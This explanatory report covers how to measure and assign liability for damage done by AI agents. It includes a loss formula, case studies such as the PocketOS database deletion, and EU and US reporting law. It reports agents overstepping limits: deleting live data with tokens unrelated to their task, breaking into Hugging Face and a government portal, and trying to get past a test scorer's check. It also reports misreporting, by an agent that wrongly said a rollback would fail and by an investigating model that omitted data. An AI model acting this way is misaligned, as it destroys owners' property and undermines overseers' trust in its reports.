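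A more unusual weakness is that the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They checked its work where they could and found that it had left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious.

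Wijk and colleagues say they saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but that they might not have noticed if it had. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages are fairly reliable because counting messages or searching for a phrase takes little judgement. The figure of 700 attackers, the motives, and the claim that agents rarely tried to hide from people all depend on the model's classifications. It would have been useful to check these by having another developer's model reread a sample.

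There are also reasons to question the inquiry's independence, most of which the investigators disclosed themselves. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The three investigators write that they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

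They stand by their substantive conclusions despite these pressures. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. They add that OpenAI answered their questions, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice when they said their data were incomplete. Without the mandatory investigations that some people have proposed, they needed OpenAI's agreement to see any of it.

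The reply is reasonable about the findings, because the report contradicts OpenAI's account of the agents' motive and describes their conduct in detail that reflects badly on the company. It is less reassuring about tone and emphasis, where the investigators say they made compromises.

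## How is the damage from an irreversible action measured?

To measure damage, an investigator has to find out which effects are still reversible and then value the residual loss, which is what remains lost after the owner has tried every available recovery. OpenAI's count of the machines and code repositories that its agents reached helps Hugging Face clean up, but it doesn't measure what Hugging Face lost, because a company can rebuild a machine but can't take back a repository that someone else has copied.

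### Four grades of reversibility

Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. It counts actions in a test environment as reversible, along with some that go through other companies' services. The list is meant to help decide which agents need live monitoring, and for that purpose it makes sense to assume that a deletion can't be undone. It is too coarse for use after an incident, because some deleted databases can be restored within minutes and others can't be restored at all. An investigator can instead grade an action by the best recovery still available.

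In the best case, the owner can undo the action directly and lose nothing. In November 2025, for example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) extended its recycle bin to whole storage volumes. According to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), an owner can restore a deleted volume, including everything written since the last snapshot, within a chosen retention period.

If that is impossible, the owner may be able to restore the data from a copy, but only as it was at the restore point. Railway offers two kinds of copy. A volume backup returns a database to the time of a snapshot. Point-in-time recovery also archives a log of changes, so it can return the database to any moment the archive covers. If the snapshot dates from midnight and an agent deletes the database at 15:00, the snapshot lacks 15 hours of changes, while point-in-time recovery can restore the data as it was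 at 14:59. Restoring can also do damage. On Railway, restoring an older snapshot deletes every backup made after it, so someone who picks the wrong date in a hurry may destroy a better copy.

For some actions, compensation is the only remedy. If the bicycle shop's agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier can return the money, but only by agreeing to make a new payment. A misdirected email may require an apology or a correction, but the original stays in the recipient's inbox.

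Sometimes nothing works, because the agent destroyed the only copy or private information reached people who can't be made to forget it.

| Action | Usual grade | Better if | Worse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Restored from copies | The service holds deleted data for a time, so the owner can undo the deletion directly | The agent destroyed the last copy |
| Payment | Compensated only | The payment is still pending and the bank can cancel it | The recipient refuses to repay or has disappeared |
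| Sent message | Compensated only | The mail service delays delivery and the sender cancels in time | The recipient has already acted on it |
| Disclosure | Not recoverable | The secret is a key or password, which the owner can replace | Outsiders have passed copies on |

Replacing a leaked key makes the old key useless, even though it is no longer secret, but there is no equivalent fix for a customer's leaked medical history.

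The grade can also get worse before anyone notices the action. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a Trellix survey of 600 security chiefs, who put the time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours and the time to respond at another eight. Those fifteen hours fit within a 48-hour undo period. But if an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and staff notice at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and they will need a backup.

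### What the agent could reach and what it harmed

An agent's credentials may give it access to far more than it harms. Adversa AI, a security company, describes a case from October 2025 in which Mike Wolak, a developer, reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had run a command on his computer that deleted files starting from the topmost folder. The command covered the whole machine, but the logs contained thousands of refusals because the agent had no permission to delete the system's own folders. It did have permission to delete Wolak's files, and he lost weeks or months of project work.

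Suppose a token can reach 12 databases with 60,000 records in total. An agent uses it to delete one database of 4,000 records, and the owner restores 3,500 of them. The reach is 60,000 records, the initial damage is 4,000 and the residual loss is 500. The reach is a good reason to replace the token quickly, but reporting 60,000 lost records would overstate the residual loss by a factor of 120.

The amount of money an agent moves can differ from the amount lost. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data-security company Cyera, retells a user's report that Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, without permission. The user had asked it only to close one trading position. The money went from one of the user's wallets to another, so the user could move it back unless trading losses in the second wallet had used it up first.

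When an agent exposes data, investigators may only be able to measure how much could have been accessed. Halamish and Tokarev also cite a customer-service chatbot at the retailer Sears that exposed 3.7 million customer records through a publicly accessible system. Without access logs, nobody can tell how many of those records outsiders opened, and the company may have to treat all 3.7 million customers as affected. Better access logs allow a narrower finding. In June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, including files that were not public. Help Net Security reports that the agent apparently did not open personal medical information.

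### A formula for the loss

Once the investigator knows what came back and when, a simple sum gives the loss:

loss = downtime cost + rebuilding labour + value of records never recovered + losses to others

or, in symbols,

*L* = *Hc* + *Rw* + *Nv* + *E*.

Here *H* is the number of hours the system was down, and *c* is the cost of each hour. *R* is the number of hours staff spent rebuilding data, and *w* is the cost of an hour's work. *N* is the number of records that were never recovered, *v* is their average value, and *E* covers losses to customers and other outsiders.

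In a hypothetical case, an agent deletes the database of a company that manages bookings for van-hire firms, and the newest usable copy is three months old. The system is down for 30 hours at $400 an hour, which costs $12,000. Staff spend 120 hours at $60 an hour rebuilding bookings from emails and payment records, which costs $7,200. They never recover 500 records worth $80 each, which adds $40,000. The total is $59,200, excluding losses to others.

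Now suppose the company had a copy only an hour old and could use it immediately. The system might be back in two hours, and staff might spend three hours re-entering the last few bookings and fail to recover one of them. The loss would be $800 + $180 + $80 = $1,060, less than 2% of the original figure.

A copy is much less useful if nobody finds it in time. If a complete copy turns up after 30 hours, when staff have already finished their 120 staff-hours of rebuilding, the company saves only the $40,000 for the missing records.

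| | Three-month-old copy | Hour-old copy, ready at once | Complete copy, found after 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | $12,000 | $800 | $12,000 |
| Rebuilding labour | $7,200 | $180 | $7,200 |
| Records never recovered | $40,000 | $80 | $0 |
| Total before losses to others | $59,200 | $1,060 | $19,200 |

With the three-month-old copy, the missing records make up about two-thirds of the loss, but their value is the least certain number in the calculation. Payroll records can support the $60 wage, but no invoice shows what a booking record is worth. At $20 a record the total would be $29,200, and at $200 it would be $119,200. An investigator should therefore publish the number of missing records and the assumed value separately, so that readers can substitute their own estimate.

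It is easy to count the same loss twice. If staff rebuild a lost booking, the loss is the time they spent, so the booking's value should not also be counted under unrecovered records. Downtime losses should include only profit the company never recovers, not every missed sale, because some customers will book the next day.

Compensation can cause double counting too. Suppose ten van-hire firms each spend 15 hours at $25 an hour sorting out their bookings. That adds $3,750, for a total of $62,950. If the booking company then gives those firms $3,000 in credit, the total does not change, because the credit only moves part of the loss from the firms to the company.

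### PocketOS before and after the recovery

The April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses, shows how much such an estimate can change within two days. The most detailed early account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on the Saturday after the deletion.

On Friday 24 April, the coding agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task to delete PocketOS's storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nothing in Railway's process had warned him that it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request, with no confirmation step.

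The backups that PocketOS relied on were on the same volume. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Crane calls the warning buried. The newest copy he could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Three months of reservations and new customer accounts were missing. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. Stripe was still billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database, and Crane expected that problem alone to take weeks to fix. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

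Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer, which listed the rules the agent had broken and called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause, and this one was also wrong about the damage.

Railway had another copy of the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events like hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on its screen. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data were back. Railway agrees, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets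 their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the restoration more cautiously as "apparently in full".

On Saturday evening, a fair estimate of PocketOS's loss would have included the value of every booking that nobody could reconstruct. By Sunday, the recovery had reduced that part to zero or close to it, but it could not undo the downtime or the day of manual work. It may have added some labour, because someone presumably had to merge the weekend's reconstructed bookings with the recovered ones. No outsider can estimate the loss in dollars without PocketOS's own figures for hours and wages, but the loss follows the same pattern as in the example of the invented company that finds a complete copy after 30 hours.

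Even the length of the recovery depends on when it is measured from. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. But PocketOS's customers had been without their data since Friday. Crane had also tagged Cooper in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a reply from Cooper. An incident report that listed the outage as 30 minutes would omit almost all of it.

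Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume through the same interface and asked whether Railway had a copy (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer did not mention an AI agent. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread later closed automatically for inactivity, so the outcome is unknown. If Railway kept disaster backups for everyone, as Abdelwahab writes, this customer's data may have been recoverable too, and "permanent" may have meant only that customers could not reverse the deletion themselves. Before recording data as lost, an investigator should ask the provider about every copy it holds, including copies the customer can't see.

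### Losses that look permanent, and one that was

An agent, like a support employee, can be wrong about whether data can be recovered. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a project by Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze on changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and it worked. If he had accepted the agent's reply, he would have rebuilt data that he could have restored.

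Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a more useful reply. William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message that listed the files the agent had deleted, said it had not restored them, and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, an online storage service. The files were recovered from there, so Baude lost some time but no notes.

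The damage lasted much longer at *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish competition show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the production company, Mastiff, lost the finished edit of a whole season. Its backup system had failed, although the raw footage survived. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites an estimate in the newspaper Aftonbladet that several hundred days of work had disappeared and several hundred people would have to help replace it. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November 2026 to 2027.

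That edit is not recoverable, but people can make another from the footage, so most of the direct loss is labour. If "several hundred" means 300 eight-hour days, and an hour costs $60 as in the invented example, redoing the work would cost

300 × 8 × $60 = $144,000.

That is more than twice the invented company's loss, even though the producers still have all their source material. The figure excludes whatever TV4 loses by having no new season to broadcast in November.

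Whether an AI agent deleted the edit is disputed. Aftonbladet's sources said that Mastiff had let an agent into its server. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* gives TV4's replies in order. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing about AI involvement, then that no "independently acting" agent was involved, and finally that, according to its investigation, the cause was the human factor at Mastiff and not AI. Giving an agent too much access would also be a human factor, so the denials leave some room for doubt, and TV4 has not published its investigation. The $144,000 estimate would be the same whoever deleted the files, but the dispute matters for counting agent incidents.

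### Testing recovery before an accident

Researchers can measure damage more precisely in an experiment than after an accident, because they know what was there beforehand. In Shapira and colleagues' trial, for example, the agent Ash claimed to have deleted a secret, and the owner could check the mailbox to see whether it had. But the trial does not show how often agents destroy things or succeed in restoring them.

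An organisation can measure its own rate of recovery with a drill. Staff copy a database, let an agent delete the copy, restore it from the usual backups, and compare the result with the original record by record. Each drill gives the hours of downtime, the hours of labour and the number of missing records to use in the formula.

It takes many drills to show that recovery is reliable. If restoration failed one time in ten, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be

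0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

Thirty successful drills are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but poor evidence that it is below 5%, because a system with a 5% failure rate would pass all 30 about a fifth of the time.

Drills also cover only the routes somebody thought to test. When Crane first reported the PocketOS deletion, Cooper replied that it should not be possible and that Railway had "evals for this", meaning tests of how its systems behave. Cooper later told ABC News that the agent had used an old endpoint that lacked the delay protecting other deletions. A drill through Railway's dashboard would have succeeded every time without testing that endpoint.

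The test copy also has to be separate from the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to repair some software by working only on copies. The copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Git, the developer's version-control software, still listed thousands of filenames but had lost their contents, and there was no copy on another machine. The story rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weak evidence that this happened exactly as described. But the mechanism is ordinary, so anyone planning a drill should check for such links first.

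### What Cyera's 344 cases can show

Halamish and Tokarev made the largest of these attempts to count the damage across incidents. They gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using sources including the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. They cleaned and sorted the reports with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to businesses and concluded that in 188 of them an autonomous system had caused harm without any attacker.

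The published counts don't fit together well. The study divides the incidents by impact into 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data or secrets, and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, which is more than 188 but less than 344. The study doesn't explain whether the categories overlap or which cases they cover.

The breakdown of the 137 damage cases also differs between the text and the chart.

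| Type of damage | Count in the text | Count in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletion is the largest group in both columns. But the number of financial cases falls by nearly half from one column to the other, so it isn't a reliable basis for a cost estimate.

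Some cases may be the same event described in different ways. An earlier version of the study lists three incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. Halamish and Tokarev describe them as separate incidents: one in a research pipeline, one in a system of several agents, and one in a program that made 2.3 million requests over a weekend. Three separate incidents could have led to identical bills, but it is at least as likely that one striking story changed as people retold it.

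The earlier version also states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although it is dated 28 May, a month after Crane and Railway announced the recovery. The current version drops that claim but still does not mention the recovery. Readers can check the PocketOS case because it is well known, but for most of the other 343 cases they would have to trust the study's sorting.

The study also includes a broad range of incidents. Its examples of service disruption include robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers, and its examples of exposed data include the Sears chatbot, where misconfigured storage or access controls may have been to blame. It counts the AWS outage as well, which Amazon blames on access controls. The 188 cases without an attacker therefore probably include many misconfigurations, not only model errors.

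Cyera sells data-security products, and the study recommends the kinds of controls that such companies sell. Still, requiring approval before a deletion would plausibly have prevented many of the cases in the largest group, and the long list of dropped databases shows that the danger is real. The claim that the proposed controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases needs more support, because the study does not show an analysis of what would have happened in each case.

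### Why surveys give such different answers

Surveys can reach incidents that never became public. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, reported in April that 65% of respondents had experienced an incident related to AI agents in the past year. The survey drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January. Among organisations with incidents, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial losses, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Since only 65% had an incident at all, the share of all respondents with a financial loss is

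0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 23%.

None of the respondents who had an incident reported that it had no material impact. That is surprising, because blocked or quickly reversed actions ought to be common. Perhaps respondents counted something as an incident only if it hurt them. If so, the survey measures how often agents cause noticeable harm, not how often they go wrong.

Five days before announcing that survey, the Cloud Security Alliance published another in which 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent. If the 418 responses were a random sample, chance would usually shift the 65% by no more than five points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 65% and 47%. The surveys asked different questions, and "security incident" is narrower than "AI agent-related incident". The respondents may also have differed.

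Help Net Security reports an even higher figure from the Trellix survey: 95% of the companies had an insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system in the past year. Help Net Security notes that this figure includes any link at all and doesn't show how many incidents were serious. Among the 587 companies with an insider incident, respondents attributed an average of 28% of incidents to AI or autonomous systems and 43% to careless or accidental actions by people.

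The surveys' sponsorship is a further reason for caution, because companies that sell protection have an interest in defining incidents broadly. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey of 418 professionals and helped write the questions, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results. Zenity, another vendor, commissioned the survey with the 47% figure. The surveys are still reasonable evidence that many organisations have had some trouble with agents.

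They are not evidence of how often an agent fails. A survey asks whether an organisation had at least one incident, and the answer depends on how many agents it runs. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year. An organisation with 100 agents then has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of at least one incident. If each agent has a 10% chance and the organisation runs only ten, the result is

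1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A survey could hardly tell these organisations apart, although an agent in the second is ten times as likely to cause an incident.

### Why nobody can give a failure rate or a total cost

A failure rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for one, such as agents in use or tasks completed. Few organisations could supply the second number even for their own agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% had agents in their systems that they had not known about.

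Without the number of tasks agents performed, a count of incidents is compatible with almost any rate. If Cyera's 188 cases came from a million agent tasks, the rate would be about one in 5,300. If they came from a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million. The same problem affects reports about a particular product. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Usually, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake, most often when users had given it full access without a sandbox. This finding can help people prevent the fault, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the fault is.

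Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to tools that let agents act unattended. They may be right, but if cases grew fivefold while the use of agents grew tenfold, the risk per task would have halved. Journalists were also paying more attention by 2026, so a deletion that would have gone unnoticed a year earlier could become a news story.

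Press coverage favours sudden, dramatic damage. Crane's post about a database deleted in nine seconds drew more than 6.8 million views, but an agent that slowly fills a database with wrong figures may never come to anyone's attention. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic public cases and almost certainly undercounts those that leave no trace. Deletions make up nearly half of the real-world damage in their data, partly because people are more likely to notice and publish them.

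News reports also tend to preserve the loss as it first appeared. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which was a reasonable reading of Crane's original post. A total based on such articles will include data that the owners later recovered. Reports can also understate the loss if a company announces a full recovery before finding gaps.

Public databases solve some of these problems. The AI Incident Database groups three reports about PocketOS under one incident, number 1469, so one deletion isn't counted three times. Its summary includes Railway's help in recovering the data but gives no figure for the cost. A researcher who combined this database with Cyera's list would also count PocketOS twice, because Cyera used the database as a source.

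The main obstacle to totaling the damage is the lack of monetary values. Costs are easiest to find when an agent runs up a bill, because the provider sends an invoice. An earlier version of Halamish and Tokarev's paper cites one coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours. There is no invoice for a lost database or a leaked customer list. Applying the average bill to all 344 cases would assume that these losses are similar in size to the bills from a few expensive loops, and there is no reason to think they are.

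Even a nearly complete list of costs could give a badly wrong total. Suppose 99 incidents cost $5,000 each and one costs $5 million. If the company behind the largest incident keeps it quiet, a researcher who has found the other 99 will report a total of $495,000, when the true total is $5,495,000. Companies have the most reason to keep quiet about their largest losses, so insurers pricing cover for agents can't safely rely on public totals.

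## Who must keep records, report the incident and pay for the damage?

A company can often keep its largest agent losses quiet without breaking the law. Whether it has to keep records, report the loss to an authority or compensate somebody depends on what the agent was for, who suffered the loss and, in many cases, what caused it. The bicycle shop may be able to claim on its cyber insurance if hidden text in a supplier's note led its agent to delete the "customers" table, but the same policy may pay nothing if the model made the deletion without such interference. The cause matters much less under Europe's new product liability law, but the shop could not sue under that law in either case.

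### Logs and reports under the EU AI Act

The main record-keeping and incident-reporting duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. If a housing association rents an agent from a software supplier, the supplier is the provider and the association is the deployer.

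A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that are useful for purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after sale, but it prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show, among other things, when each use began and ended and who checked the result. For other systems, a provider could log the name and time of each tool call, leave out the context window, and argue that it had complied.

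Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the duty for providers, and *Article 26* (European Commission) sets it for deployers. Some purposes require a longer period, and data protection law can require a different one.

Providers must report any "serious incident", meaning an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes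 aware of the incident.

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The duty to report therefore depends on causal attribution, but the standard is low. Amazon's argument that its December outage was "user error" and "not AI" would be a weak reason not to report it, because Kiro's choice was at least an indirect cause. For other reasons, the outage was probably not a serious incident. The two-day limit is harder to apply because it depends on whether the disruption is irreversible. PocketOS needed about two days to learn that its data had survived. An electricity company in the same position might have to report before it knew whether the disruption was irreversible, and the law allows an incomplete first report for that reason.

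After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would have been useful in several of the cases above, where outsiders could not tell whether the model had changed since the incident. But the rule binds the provider of the high-risk system, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may have no power to stop the model's developer from updating it.

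A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. According to Freshfields, a provider counts as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours, a figure from draft guidance the Commission issued in September 2025.

### Why most business agents fall outside

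A system can be high-risk through a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, or through its use in a sensitive area. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight such areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Coding, answering a shop's email and clearing out a database are not among them. From what is publicly known, the PocketOS agent and Kiro would not have been high-risk, and neither would the bicycle shop's agent.

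Putting an agent inside a regulated product doesn't automatically change this. The product route covers safety components, but according to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a system intended solely for automation, convenience or user assistance does not perform a safety function.

An office agent can still become high-risk if its job changes. An agent that ranks CVs for a recruiter falls in the employment area, and one that approves personal loans falls in the essential services area. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final decision.

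The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and most ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. They reached the real world, but nobody had planned a real-world test, so it is doubtful that the exception for real-world testing applies.

Article 55 matters more for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Latham & Watkins, it requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to notify the Commission's AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents. This duty attaches to the model, so it applies whether a customer uses the model for hiring or for tidying files. The EU did not postpone this duty in 2026.

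### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU postponed much of the rest through the Digital Omnibus on AI, its first major amendment to the Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the start of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Those sections contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, so the logging and retention duties do not apply yet. The start was delayed because, according to the recitals, late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

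Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not change the date it applies from. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the reporting duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for systems in one group of regulated products. That reading is sound based on the dates alone.

Two other provisions make it doubtful that the duty has much effect today. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a provider can argue that no system has that status yet. Article 111, as amended, also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system on sale now is in that group. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. A cautious provider would report anyway,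 but until at least December 2027 a provider would have a credible legal argument for not reporting.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role, which now includes supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would cover a coding agent that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, but not Cursor running Claude. In these cases the Office can demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, order the company to retain data, enter its premises and copy its records. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

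Dehghantanha and Homayoun noted that outside investigators have no standard way to obtain evidence from a provider. The new powers give one regulator, the Office, a way to do so, but it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an injured party who wants the transcript to claim compensation has to get it some other way.

### California and New York

The two American laws regulate developers of the most powerful models, not ordinary deployers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists only four jurisdictions, including California, that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by November 2025. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

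A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

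Only that last item could plausibly cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were taking a test of hacking, not of deception, and many of them tried to get past the check they believed the scorer would make. Whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is debatable. Deleting a company's database would fall far short of qualifying, even if it ruined the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds resemble those in California's law, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. A shorter deadline gets a warning out sooner, but the first report will usually contain less about the cause. OpenAI took 37 days to publish its technical report after finding Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files.

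These deadlines also give the developer considerable discretion. They run from the discovery or determination of an incident, not from the harm, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report.

### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how long that can take. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the government statistics portal mentioned earlier, which was a Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, before a hearing in October.

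The government therefore learned of the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know for most of that time. After discovering the access in August, it took between ten and about 40 days to give notice, depending on the date of discovery. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it discovered the access on or after 26 August, and it would have missed a 72-hour deadline in any case.

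Neither American law would have set such a deadline here, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. California, New York and Article 73 all require a report to an authority, but none requires the developer to notify the owner of the computer its agent entered. Stricter deadlines would not change that. In this case the owner was a government. A private company would have to rely on data protection law, a contract or the developer's goodwill to be notified, although it is the party that can close the security hole and check its own logs before they expire.

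### One deleted-data claim under the new product liability rules

The EU has rewritten its rules on compensation for damage caused by defective products. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so nobody can yet bring a claim under it. It counts software as a product, however the customer receives it, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless.

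Suppose that in March 2027 a translator named Marta buys a newly released agent for her home computer and asks it to remove duplicate photographs. The agent deletes the duplicates, but also every remaining picture of her children and a folder of translations for clients. She has no backup, and a data recovery firm charges her €900 to retrieve most of the photographs.

Marta can sue because she is a natural person. She can claim for the destruction of the photographs, including the €900, but not for the translations, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used them privately. It excludes physical property only if the owner used it exclusively for work. National law determines whether she can get compensation for the distress of losing the photographs that were never recovered.

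| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Cost of recovering the family photographs | Yes |
| The same photographs, if she can download them again free of charge | Usually no material loss to claim |
| Translations for clients | No, professional data |
| Private photographs leaked but not destroyed | Not as destroyed data, though data protection law may help |
| A company's deleted customer table | No, the claimant is a company and the data are professional |

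Marta normally has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She can show the court the empty folder, but the manufacturer may have the transcript. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask her for evidence, such as the computer.

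The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. Deleting unique photographs after a request to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction. It would look less like one if the user had asked the agent to "clear out the old stuff".

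Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Under the directive's recitals, which use AI as an example, she need not explain how the system works to show that proof is difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

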